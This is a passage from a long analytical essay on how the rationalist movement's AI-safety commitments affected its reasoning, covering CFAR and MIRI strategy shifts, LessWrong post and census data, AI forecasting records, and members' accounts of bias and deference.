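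The last promise is the opposite of Sidgwick's secret morality, which works only while most people don't know about it. It rules out using seemingly neutral workshops to recruit people, since participants who knew the purpose would be on their guard. It is less useful against the lawyer's objection, because staff who unknowingly keep the exercises that favour their cause have no secret to reveal. They would sincerely say they chose those exercises because they work. To catch that bias, CFAR would have needed a test that didn't depend on the staff's judgment, such as comparing participants' forecasts on questions unrelated to AI before and after a workshop.

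Salamon also said that CFAR would continue the general workshops and put about as much work into them as before. She valued having an independent community of rationalists, and CFAR still needed the income. She doubted there was enough money or staff for a separate neutral organisation. But Galef was about to launch Convergence, a small project to help people in technology and universities find the underlying causes of their disagreements. It would take no position on AI.

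In reply to the critic who wanted two organisations, Salamon agreed that wording was important and deleted a sentence describing CFAR's aim as "explicitly AI Safety". Her post's title had already misled at least one reader, who at first read it as "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety". Similar confusion followed when a member posted a statement for others to agree or disagree with, *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016). In the discussion, Salamon wished for a "wrong question" button. She wanted CFAR to stand for "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but said she hadn't found a clear way to put it.

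Her phrase resembles Bernard Williams's view that accuracy is useful to a community only if people value it for itself, though it sounds contradictory. A researcher who checks her conclusions only when she thinks the check will help AI safety may skip the check that would have shown her plan to be useless. So someone who cares about AI safety has reason to want researchers who care about the truth for its own sake. But the two aims can conflict, for instance if careful thinking leads a talented participant to leave AI safety for another field, and it is unclear from her phrase whether CFAR should count that as a success.

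A longer mission statement appeared on CFAR's website the same month. According to the comments on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016), it promised to train a few people who were "in an unusually good position to help the world". One reader asked for evidence that these people were better placed than other equally intelligent people in rich countries. Another asked what CFAR's earlier workshops for AI researchers and on AI safety strategy had led to. The December 2016 announcement therefore partly acknowledged in public what CFAR was already doing.

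### CFAR after 2016

CFAR was active from 2012 to 2020 and then inactive until mid-2025, according to CFAR (2025). In its first eight years it ran about sixty retreats of four days or more. Its longer programmes had roughly 1,900 attendances, including repeat attendances by some people.

Salamon writes in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that around 2020 she came to think too much of her work at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI aimed at getting large numbers of people to share the same information and outlook. That is close to the signal-boosting she had renounced in 2016, so the slogan did not reliably describe what CFAR did.

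When CFAR returned in 2025, it asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so as not to claim to be the only proper one. It held a workshop in California that November and planned another in Texas for January. About two thirds of the material came from the old workshops. The rest included ideas from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the architect Christopher Alexander, and Salamon hoped for visitors from many schools of thought. She still said that accuracy was what made these "rationality" workshops. She wrote that talking about auras or reincarnation might help some visitors describe a pattern, but that anyone who took such things literally would make bad predictions.

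In December 2025 she said CFAR no longer chose its activities by working backwards from what would help with AI, and no longer tried to recruit people to AI safety or persuade anyone to support better AI policy. The first principle on her list was "Truth is crucial", which she said the old CFAR had shared. She wanted participants to rely on their own judgment and to adopt a technique only if they could see it helping them.

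CFAR had once tried to make large numbers of people more rational, for example through Galef's book and contributions to university courses, but Salamon said it was no longer actively trying to. It was offering workshops to people who enjoyed them, not returning to the hopes of 2009. Kingsley and pregreene, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026, which CFAR hoped would feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

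At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. The November workshop had lost around $28,400, and Salamon expected the four planned for 2026 to lose about $130,600 in total. All the instructors now worked part-time, which reduced costs and meant that most of the staff didn't rely on CFAR alone for their income. Salamon said she would close CFAR rather than return to its old way of raising money. CFAR later reported that its appeal for donations had fallen short of its target, but the money helped pay for the two workshops scheduled for January and September.

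The new policy removed one source of pressure, because CFAR no longer asked donors to believe that their money would make AI safer, but some pressure may have remained. In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and $166,000 from a private donor. Some former colleagues also doubted that CFAR should resume. Duncan Sabien, who had directed the curriculum, publicly advised people not to attend because he distrusted the motives and methods of some of the staff.

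CFAR's history only partly fits the story of an epistemic project that became a policy project. It adopted AI safety as an official focus in 2016 and had dropped it by 2025. In its main statements from both years, CFAR described training people to think and did not commit to policy advocacy. It came closest in 2016, when a reader asked whether people working on policy would be welcome at its workshops and was told that CFAR would love to train them.

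### MIRI's turn to governments and the public

For most of its history, MIRI concentrated on technical research into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. It later became a policy organisation, but it had never been mainly a school of reasoning. In a 2023 *Time* article headed "Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", Yudkowsky called for governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems.

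MIRI announced a change of direction at the end of 2024. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong post calling for more governance work, quotes the announcement. MIRI would continue to support some alignment research, but it now thought a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. It would therefore focus on "informing policymakers and the general public about the dire situation" and trying to get them to respond.

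MIRI no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, so it was instrumentally rational to try something else that might work. Moving from research to persuasion doesn't by itself suggest that MIRI cared less about accuracy. Its belief about research might still be wrong, and a statement of strategy does little to show whether it is.

In 2016 Salamon argued that spreading current opinions would achieve little, because none of them could make AI safe. By 2024 MIRI wanted others to adopt its opinion that governments should halt the most advanced research. Officials can act on that without understanding alignment, and a halt becomes more likely as more officials and voters support it. The two arguments are compatible, since Salamon's concerns a research problem and MIRI's a political decision. But MIRI was now trying to persuade people of its current view, which Salamon had warned against.

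Experiments on persuasion suggest why this might be risky. Debaters who had prepared a case for just 15 minutes became more confident in the facts that supported it. MIRI's staff had believed that AI was dangerous long before they began campaigning, so the campaign can't have created that belief, but it could make the belief harder to revise. Someone who has spent years telling officials that catastrophe is nearly certain would be embarrassed to tell them that the chance is only 20%.

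The campaign reached a wider audience in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that if anyone builds AI that surpasses human intelligence, everyone will die.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

MIRI gave three reasons for speaking this way.

One reason MIRI gave for speaking candidly was that other organisations already took a more pragmatic approach, building coalitions and trading favours. MIRI said that many of those organisations' employees privately agreed with it but gave the public a weaker message, which left room for somebody more candid. Whether this was fair to the other organisations is disputed. Another reason was that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. The most important reason was that MIRI wanted drastic measures and believed that only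 "the full unvarnished message" would move people to take them.

All three are claims about what works. They have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's earlier arguments that lying usually backfires. If MIRI found that a softer message won more votes for a halt, these reasons would no longer support candour. Its staff may well value honesty for its own sake too, and not mention it because people explaining a strategy naturally concentrate on its advantages. But these reasons don't show whether MIRI would stay candid when candour hurt its cause.

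There is a little evidence that bluntness can succeed. According to the same LessWrong post, Control AI, a campaign group, sent unsolicited emails to members of the British parliament and got sixty meetings, after which twenty of those they met signed a statement taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. This one-in-three rate surprised people in AI safety who heard about it. However, nobody tried a milder message on a similar group of politicians for comparison. Agreeing to take a danger seriously is also a much smaller step than supporting an international halt to research, which MIRI thinks a softer message can't win.

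One commenter on the post accused MIRI and its allies of being blunt about their main conclusion while leaving out other things they believe. In the commenter's view, they talk a great deal about stopping AI, because almost anyone can understand a common enemy, and avoid the harder question of what a superintelligent AI should want if someone did build it safely. Yudkowsky had once proposed an answer, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The commenter worried that outsiders notice the silence and imagine sinister reasons for it. The commenter didn't think the reasons were sinister, but suspected that political convenience had influenced what MIRI's staff came to see as important.

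Another participant thought the question wasn't relevant yet, because if nobody can solve alignment in the time that remains, it makes no practical difference what goal people would have liked to give the AI. That is a good defence if the premise is true, but the commenter also disputed the premise, arguing that researchers could probably prevent AI systems from deceiving people and that this would solve most of the problem. An official who accepted this argument would see much less need for a halt, and would want to hear about the benefits of safe AI before deciding to delay them.

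MIRI's published statements don't show whether the commenter's suspicion is right. An employee could have signed the same announcement whether they had stopped discussing the question because it was politically awkward or because they had honestly concluded that it no longer mattered.

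## What post counts, surveys and forecasts show

MIRI's and CFAR's strategy statements show what the two organisations intended, but most rationalists never worked for either. Other evidence covers more of the movement. LessWrong posts show what the site's users write about, users report their beliefs in a census, and some rationalists have made forecasts about AI that have since proved right or wrong.

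### The rise of AI posts

LessWrong sorts its posts with a few broad tags. The AI tag covers everything from the mathematics of alignment to legislation, and the rationality tag covers both instrumental and epistemic rationality. A member of the team that runs the site reported in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) that none of these tags accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. The number of AI posts rose sharply in April 2022, and by that autumn the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

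According to the team member, Yudkowsky published two very pessimistic posts about humanity's chances of surviving AI around the same time that Google and OpenAI announced impressive new systems. New programmes were also bringing people into full-time work on AI safety, so some of the growth probably came from newcomers who had always meant to write about AI rather than from existing members who had lost interest in reasoning.

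Posts about rationality and other subjects continued at about the same rate. Suppose people write 300 posts in a month, including 75 about AI and 60 about rationality. If AI posts increase to 300 and nothing else changes, AI's share rises from 25% to 57%, and rationality's falls from 20% to 11%. Someone who looks only at the percentages would think interest in rationality had nearly halved, although the number of posts about it is the same.

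So in 2022 posts about reasoning fell as a share of the site but not in number. By August 2026 LessWrong listed 20,017 posts under AI, 5,966 under rationality and 8,043 under "world modeling", which covers subjects such as physics and history. These totals include posts from the site's early years, so they don't show whether people now write fewer posts about rationality than they did in 2021.

The number of posts can also stay steady while the people writing them change. The team member most wanted essays on reasoning from people who had thought hard and achieved something as a result, but said that such people were increasingly busy with AI and that much of the other writing about rationality seemed ungrounded. If so, the site could have lost some of its best work on reasoning without publishing fewer posts.

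The LessWrong team tried to push back. It published CFAR's handbook as a series of posts and made a short selection of Yudkowsky's founding essays for newcomers who wouldn't read all 400 or so. In January 2023 it changed the front page, as it announced in *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*. Readers' votes give each post a score called karma, which helps determine how prominently it appears. The site began adding 10 karma to posts on rationality and world modeling when ranking them, unless a reader had already chosen other settings. A post with 15 karma would rank like one with 25, but a post with 200 would hardly benefit.

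The team called this a reminder of the site's core values, and said LessWrong was not defined by its interest in AI. It also expected that the people who solved alignment would have studied broadly. The team member who wrote about the surge in AI posts had argued that "AI needs Rationality", while admitting that a prominent AI researcher disagreed. Like Salamon at CFAR, the team valued clear thinking partly because it could help with AI safety.

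Because the new settings changed what people saw rather than what they wrote, comparing AI's share of the front page before and after January 2023 would partly measure the effect of the team's decision.

Readers reacted differently to the AI posts. One complained that the posts seldom cited earlier work, which made it impossible to tell at a glance whether an idea was new. This reader had almost stopped reading them and visited the site less often. Another, who lived in the countryside and had no technical training, found the talk of doom so upsetting that they had hidden the AI tag and were close to blocking the whole site. A third came almost entirely for the AI posts. If enough people leave or arrive for such reasons, the mix of interests on the site will change even if no individual's interests do.

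### What counts as a post about policy

Most posts with the AI tag have nothing to do with governments, so the tag is a poor measure of the movement's interest in policy. In April 2025, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* complained that LessWrong barely discussed the subject. Another user thought this was plainly wrong, classified a sample of AI posts, and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were "maybe". The original poster looked at the titles in the same list and found only 12–15%, or 9–13% excluding the complaint itself, which was in the sample.

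The original poster and the user who made the list disagreed about which posts counted as AI policy posts. The user had included everything with some relevance to AI policy, such as the long news roundups by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which nearly always discuss policy somewhere. The original poster wanted only posts that were mainly about governance, which would exclude a roundup that spends one page in ten on a new bill. The list would count that roundup as a whole post.

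The sample was also small, since the original poster's percentages imply about 33 posts. Even in a random sample of that size, finding that 34% were relevant would be compatible with a true figure from about 20% to 50%. The user who made the list guessed that 10–20% of posts on the whole site were relevant by the same generous standard. That is plausible, because if half of all posts are about AI and 34% of those are relevant to governance, the overall share is 17%.

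Both counts include many posts that don't advocate a policy. A post predicting that a bill will fail is about governance, but it may not try to persuade officials of anything. A post's subject also doesn't show how well its writer reasoned. Someone who estimates a law's effects, gives probabilities and later checks them is practising epistemic rationality, while someone who writes a vague essay praising his friends' rationality is not, even though rationality is his subject.

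### What the census shows

The LessWrong census is a voluntary survey of the site's users and members of related communities. More than 3,000 people answered it in 2016, but only 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such studies, includes a newer census that opened in December 2025, but the latest results it lists are from the 2024 census.

In 2024, 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% "sorta" did, and 47% did not. Only about 15% worked in or studied AI. The community thus seems more varied than the front page suggests, perhaps because a fairly small number of people write most of the AI posts.

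Respondents also disagreed widely about how soon AI would transform the world. When asked for the year of the Singularity, half gave an answer between 2032 and 2060, and the median was 2040. Since 2022 the earlier date has moved closer while the later one has stayed about the same, so the answers have spread out a little. One might expect them to converge if the movement had been pressing everyone towards a single alarming view.

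The people who answer the census may not resemble those who don't. Of the 2024 respondents, 41% had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's founding essays, and 27% had written a post that appeared on the front page. The organiser refused to believe that so many ordinary users had written one. Committed members are more likely to spend half an hour on a questionnaire, and an AI researcher who uses the site only to publish technical work may never see it. The census could therefore overstate or understate the community's interest in AI.

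Some questions in the 2023 census tested accuracy directly. The organiser scored 80 people who had answered every question in a set of about six. These asked, for example, how likely it was that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024, that Hamas would still rule Gaza in June 2024, and that the respondent's guess at the weight of a Mars rover was within 10% of the truth. The average Brier score was 0.213, somewhat better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

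The 39 people who had been in the community for more than five years averaged 0.202, which was better than the other 41, who averaged 0.224. But the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Those who had read nearly all of the founding essays averaged 0.212 and the rest 0.214. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the essays, and the worst had read all or nearly all of them.

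Six questions are far too few to identify a good forecaster. Someone who correctly gives six independent events a 70% chance each should expect a score of 0.21. Luck will typically move that score up or down by about 0.075, which is as much as the respondents' scores varied. Adding more respondents wouldn't solve this, because they would all be forecasting the same few events.

The next census showed how much a score depends on the question. Respondents estimated the number of interconnected railway stations in greater Tokyo and the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth. The right number was 882, but half of the respondents guessed 200 or fewer, and nobody came within 10%. On average they had given themselves a 20% chance, so they were overconfident. Yet their average Brier score on this question was about 0.065, far better than the 0.213 on the earlier ones, because most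 knew they were guessing. A rationalist's score therefore means little unless other people have answered the same questions, and the census had no comparison group of outsiders.

The 2024 census also tested whether people would rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which is the mistake about Bill, the accountant who plays jazz. It split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day. One group rated Donald Trump's tariffs and the cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency separately, giving average probabilities of 36% and 23%. The other group gave an average of 26% to both happening together. That is higher than the 23% for the cuts alone, which looks like the fallacy, but with about a hundred people in each group, the three-point difference may be chance.

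People who had read nearly all the founding essays gave the combination only 19%, less than they gave either event alone. Those with more than five years in the community again appeared to commit the fallacy. The organiser tried half a dozen such subgroups, some with fewer than ten people, and warned that this was a fishing expedition.

Respondents' opinions of their own skills are even weaker evidence. In 2024, 36% felt very comfortable "speaking truth against social pressure", but only 21% felt very comfortable with calibration. The organiser also doubted these self-ratings. A person can practise calibration alone with a list of questions, but may not find out whether they can resist pressure from their friends until they have to.

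### Forecasting a gold medal

Forecasts are a better test when people make them publicly, long before anyone knows the answer. People made such forecasts about whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

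Yudkowsky had discussed the question in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected progress to be smoother and more predictable. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. The next year the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%.

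| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Specialists in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All of them would have done better by giving the outcome a probability of 50%. But Yudkowsky was the least wrong, since he gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did and about seven times what the superforecasters did. An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and the superforecasters equally on this sort of question should then have favoured Yudkowsky by odds of about seven to one. That is useful evidence, but the results of a few more questions could reverse those odds.

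Christiano's second forecast was much more accurate. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests up to 2025. In 2025, neither of the winning systems solved the sixth problem, which he had named as the usual test. His score on that question was 0.0016, which brings his average for the two down to 0.42. A critic or an admirer could make him look badly wrong about AI or almost perfect by picking only one of the two questions.

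The comparison is also a poor test of whether commitment to a cause distorts people's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought AI extremely dangerous and had devoted their careers to the problem, yet one gave at least twice the probability the other did. Both gave more than the superforecasters, who were generally much less worried about AI. Concern about AI may have helped the two men see its progress more clearly, but they had also studied the technology for years, and the tournament's specialists gave almost the same figure as Christiano.

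### Deep learning, the pandemic and *AI 2027*

The movement's leaders also underestimated deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data and has produced nearly all of the AI progress that now worries them. In 2016 a critic complained that MIRI was neglecting deep learning. The critic remembers Yudkowsky replying that he didn't think it would lead to human-level AI. MIRI did publish a research agenda on machine learning that year, but much of its work remained abstract mathematics. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would become.

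One reader who commented on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* traced the mistake to the founding essays, which he otherwise admired. When Yudkowsky wrote them, AI researchers disagreed about whether the brain was an efficient design worth imitating. Those who thought it wasn't saw little value in neuroscience and preferred formal mathematics. The reader placed Yudkowsky in this camp and thought his assumptions had held up poorly.

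This error doesn't fit the simplest theory of how campaigning distorts belief, because an organisation that wanted to frighten people about AI would have had reason to exaggerate the most promising method, not dismiss it. But the error did suit MIRI by making the kind of research it was already doing seem more important. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the error, because Yudkowsky's reported doubt came without a probability or a date.

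Vague claims of success are just as hard to check. Rationalists sometimes say that they recognised the danger of Covid-19 early, but their posts don't show them ahead of the experts. The same critic searched LessWrong's posts on the coronavirus and found no worried ones until mid-to-late February 2020. The *New York Times* had already reported on 2 February that leading experts thought a pandemic likely. Rationalists may still have discussed the virus earlier in private or taken more precautions than their neighbours.

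*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is much easier to check. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and surpassing human ability by the end of 2027, with many details about the months before then. For example, it forecast that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would solve 85% of the problems in a standard programming test. The best systems that summer solved about 75%. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, graded the predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

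This error, unlike the one about deep learning, made the situation look more alarming than it was. But the scenario was closer to events than a forecast of little progress would have been, and the AI Futures Project's publishing that events had fallen behind its own scenario is some evidence of honesty. The project had to decide what counted as on schedule, though, and an outsider might have been stricter. A scenario also describes one course of events instead of giving probabilities. Someone who thought it had a 10% chance of being roughly right has lost much less credibility than someone who was sure of it.

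A survey run by the group AI Digest asked a wider range of people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like the outlook of *AI 2027*. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters' combined predictions were about right on tests of AI's abilities, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who think about AI all day can easily imagine that others soon will too, so campaigners worried about its dangers might make the last error, but so might investors and programmers who aren't campaigning for anything.

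### Commitment and other causes of error

A forecaster can do well for a while because events happen to suit her bias. Suppose there are ten milestones that AI might pass in a year. An enthusiast gives each a 70% chance without looking at the details, and a sceptic gives each 30%. If AI passes seven, the enthusiast's Brier score is 0.21 and the sceptic's is 0.37, where lower is better. If it passes three, the scores are reversed. Neither set of forecasts has any resolution, because each gives every milestone the same probability. AI has progressed quickly since 2021, so this period has favoured people who expect a great deal of it, whatever their reasons.

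As with the staff of any campaign group, it is also hard to tell whether the job shaped their beliefs or they took it because of what they already believed. If campaigners who expect fast progress turn out to be right, it may be because of their technical knowledge rather than their commitment.

A fairer test would follow people from before they took policy jobs until some years afterwards, and compare them with similar people who stayed in research. Both groups would answer many of the same forecasting questions. These should include some where a campaigner has a reason to hope for a particular answer, such as whether a safety technique will fail or whether voters will support a halt to AI research, and some where she has none, such as elections in distant countries. If the people who took policy jobs got worse only on the first kind, and those who stayed in research did not get worse on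 them, the new job would be a likely cause, though not a certain one, because the jobs would not have been assigned at random.

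## Members' accounts of pressure on their beliefs

Members of the movement have written accounts of how commitment to a cause, or trust in its leaders, distorted what they or others believed. These accounts describe things that post counts and forecasts can't show, such as someone discouraging a colleague from publishing an argument. But the writers mix what they saw with what they inferred, and the people they describe often dispute the accounts.

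### Money and short timelines

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who wrote the dialogue about the puppy charity, published an essay calling short AI timelines a scam. A timeline here is a forecast of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Taylor argued that people who say AGI is close attract more money and attention than people who say it is far off, so the forecasts that reach the public will be too early even if few forecasters lie. She thought most of the distortion came from motivated reasoning that people hide from themselves.

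The essay drew on two of her own experiences. She and a colleague had discussed an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but that many of its reasons were secret because revealing them would bring AGI sooner. The colleague called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. A well-regarded person in AI safety had also discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, saying that getting people to think them through might speed up AGI.

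The rest of Taylor's account relied on history and inference. In 1982 Japan began a large project to build intelligent computers, which frightened American companies and the Defense Department into starting their own programmes. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals. American computer scientists later said in private that some colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get government money. Taylor saw something similar in the argument that safety-minded people must build AGI first because others would build it carelessly.

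Taylor also thought the AI field punished its critics. When the researcher Gary Marcus wrote on Twitter about the limits of deep learning, several AI researchers told him to propose an alternative or to make his case at academic conferences. Taylor argued that if only people with their own plan for AGI may criticise other plans, nobody can say all the plans are bad. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, replied that she had left out some context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor apologised and added a note, but maintained that the rules of the debate favoured short timelines, whatever the individual critics believed.

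Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" for reasoning that might be honest but biased. Taylor answered that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he knew he was lying. Alexander's stronger objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. She denied this. He added that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits, so the incentives of technology executives didn't explain their views. Another commenter pointed out that non-profits and universities also have a reason to exaggerate, because they sell advice about new dangers. A third said that AI researchers mostly leaned towards long timelines, because they remembered earlier funding collapses and thought long timelines sounded more respectable. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream views. Her essay identified real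 incentives but had no way to measure which were stronger.

A MIRI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, raised a different problem. Someone who thinks AGI might come soon or late may sensibly put most of their effort into the early case, because it leaves less time to prepare. Observers could then wrongly conclude that this person expects AGI soon.

The same employee defended some secrecy, comparing it with physicists keeping quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. As a compromise, another reader proposed that people publish their probabilities and say roughly how much these rested on reasons they wouldn't share. Outsiders still couldn't check those reasons, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

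### Being right for bad reasons

AI has since progressed much faster than Taylor's essay suggested it would. She wrote that she had little to add to Marcus's technical arguments. He had said in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About six years after the essay appeared, one participant in the discussion wrote that people promoting AI had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" in 2019, whatever their incentives. The 20-year forecast from the organisation Taylor did not name runs until 2039, but it now looks far more reasonable than she thought.

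This counts heavily against her view of AI but less against her claim about incentives, because a forecast can be right even if the forecaster would have made it anyway. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. Honest experts would predict this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so their prediction should raise her estimate to 53%. If experts who need funding would also predict it 90% of the time when it is true, but 60% of the time when it is false, their prediction should raise her estimate only to 27%.

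If AGI does turn out to be near, both groups will usually have been right, so their success won't show which was honest. They differ in what they say when no breakthrough is coming. A better test of Taylor's claim would therefore use forecasts with early deadlines to check whether people with more to gain from excitement about AI predicted more milestones that AI then missed.

### People who stopped trusting their own judgement

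Anna Salamon had a less accusatory explanation of how people's thinking could go wrong, and she applied it to her own organisation too. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (January 2020), she distinguished problems that teach people about the world from problems that teach them to stop noticing parts of it. Her example of the second kind came from tutoring mathematics. After some months, she realised that she had unconsciously learned to prompt her students to act as if they understood her. She felt rewarded every time a student stopped looking confused, so she got better at making students look less confused without helping them understand.

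Over 12 years, Salamon had talked with what she called "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. She guessed that this change in belief was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people wondered whether they could ever buy hot cocoa again when the money might help save the world. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach, or gave up learning mathematics for pleasure because somebody had labelled another subject more relevant to AI. Some began to doubt whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake.

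They also became unsure when to rely on their own judgement. Salamon describes people who felt they should pick somebody at MIRI or the Centre for Effective Altruism, more or less at random, and assume this person knew more than they did about their own careers. That would be a poor way to find an expert, because someone who works at MIRI may know a great deal about AI but knows little about whether a stranger would be happier as a doctor.

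Salamon thought CFAR had contributed to the problem. People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from nonsense, such as saying "I don't know" when they lack proper evidence, distrusting ideas that feel distasteful, and pursuing several goals instead of one. These habits also make it hard to think about AI, so people who wanted to help others take the subject seriously tended to weaken those habits. A participant who learned to question her distaste might judge AI more accurately, but she would have less protection against other strange ideas.

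This could make someone less accurate overall. Suppose a person hears 100 strange claims, five of them true. If she rejects them all, she makes five mistakes. If she learns to judge each claim on its merits and gets 80% of them right, she will accept four of the true claims but also 19 of the false ones, and make 20 mistakes. She might still be better off if one of the four is important enough, but the 19 could do her a lot of harm if she isn't careful about which claims she acts on.

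Salamon guessed that the effect had been "strategically significant" but "not utterly overwhelming". Her examples puzzled one reader, to whom learning not to dismiss an idea only because it seems absurd seemed like a way to see reality rather than hide it. Salamon replied that she wasn't satisfied with the distinction either. She wanted a way to describe people who blind one another even though none of them is rationalising alone.

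Her account is more credible because it reflects badly on work she had led for years. But she mostly met people who had sought her out or come to CFAR, and people who felt fine had less reason to discuss it with her. She reported no comparison with people committed to another demanding cause, such as global poverty, who may worry about hot cocoa just as much. She also said that many people found CFAR's methods helpful for thinking about AI without losing their balance, although at least one later decided this had been a mistake.

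### Public statements and political cost

Zack Davis accused the movement's leaders of choosing what to say in public to avoid political trouble. His main example was Yudkowsky's writing about transgender identity. Davis, who had been considering whether to transition, wanted a frank discussion of whether words such as "woman" should follow biological sex or gender identity. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written a series of essays about how words can be wrong. In 2018 he wrote that people who insist on using a disputed word with a particular meaning are not defending the truth by doing so. In *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Davis argues that the 2018 statement contradicts the 2008 essays, and that Yudkowsky made it for political reasons.

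Yudkowsky clarified his view of language in 2020, after a long campaign by Davis and some allies. In February 2021 he published a post recommending that people use whichever pronoun someone asks for. In the comments he warned that if he had known of very strong arguments against his position, he would probably have stayed silent, as would many other prominent members, and he told readers to allow for this. But he also said he had looked for arguments that people would be afraid to make, and had found none strong enough to change his mind. He thought it was sometimes prudent, and harmless to the community, to voice agreement with the powerful when one really agreed with them. The only alternatives he could see were to be punished for disagreeing or to say nothing about any subject on which the powerful had a view.

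Davis replied that an obvious alternative was to avoid pronouncing on subjects where one intends to leave out half the arguments. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2007 essay about a campaign manager who wants to publish a questionnaire on the candidates without the one answer that makes his candidate look bad. Yudkowsky wrote that such a person moves from reasoning to rationalisation as soon as he checks whether the facts favour his side before deciding to publish them.

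A writer who gives this warning does better than the reporter who mentions only the heads, because readers learn that some evidence may be missing, though they still have to guess how much. Yudkowsky answered that he had checked and nothing important was missing, so readers were relying on his ability to think of objections. Davis thought Yudkowsky had missed an easy one: people ask for a different pronoun because listeners already draw conclusions from pronouns, so changing the convention has drawbacks as well as benefits. Readers can accept this objection without accepting Davis's explanation for why Yudkowsky left it out.

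Yudkowsky gave another explanation, which was that the political dispute was a low priority for him and he cared more about helping people he respected to think clearly, some of whom might one day matter to AGI. Davis took this as an excuse. The explanation suggests that AI may have affected what Yudkowsky chose to write about, but it doesn't show that he misrepresented his beliefs.

Davis failed to convince many readers. One, who agreed with most of what Davis said about sex and gender, called the accusations of dishonesty "comically exaggerated". This reader could remember only Davis discussing the subject on LessWrong, and thought a few tweets were weak evidence that a whole community had stopped reasoning properly. Another read or skimmed more than 40,000 words and thought no worse of anyone Davis had accused. A third suggested that most members were too busy or too lazy to investigate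 the subject.

Another reader asked how Davis had ruled out "Kolmogorov complicity", named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who protected his work by going along with the authorities. Davis answered that he wasn't alleging anything worse. He objected that Yudkowsky had gone beyond avoiding a sensitive subject and changed what he said about how words work, which did wider damage because people use words to think about everything.

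In the comments on *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, a later part of the same memoir, one participant suggested judging the harm of silence by whether people could use the missing information in their own decisions. The participant argued that rationalists lose relatively little by avoiding climate policy, because hardly any of them can affect it, whereas people might rely on a city's distorted figures for violent crime when deciding where to live. By that standard, silence about sex and gender would matter little to most members and a great deal to someone deciding whether to transition.

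Davis's account is also evidence of deference, although mostly his own. He wrote that he had trusted Yudkowsky far more than he should have, and felt like the victim of false advertising. One reader asked why he cared so much what one man thought, and compared him to Martin Luther attacking the Pope. The reader said that thousands of people had read the founding essays, taken what they found useful, and paid little attention to Yudkowsky's later opinions. Davis conceded that the reader was perhaps wiser, but believed many others had made the same mistake he had.

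### Did pursuing success make beliefs worse?

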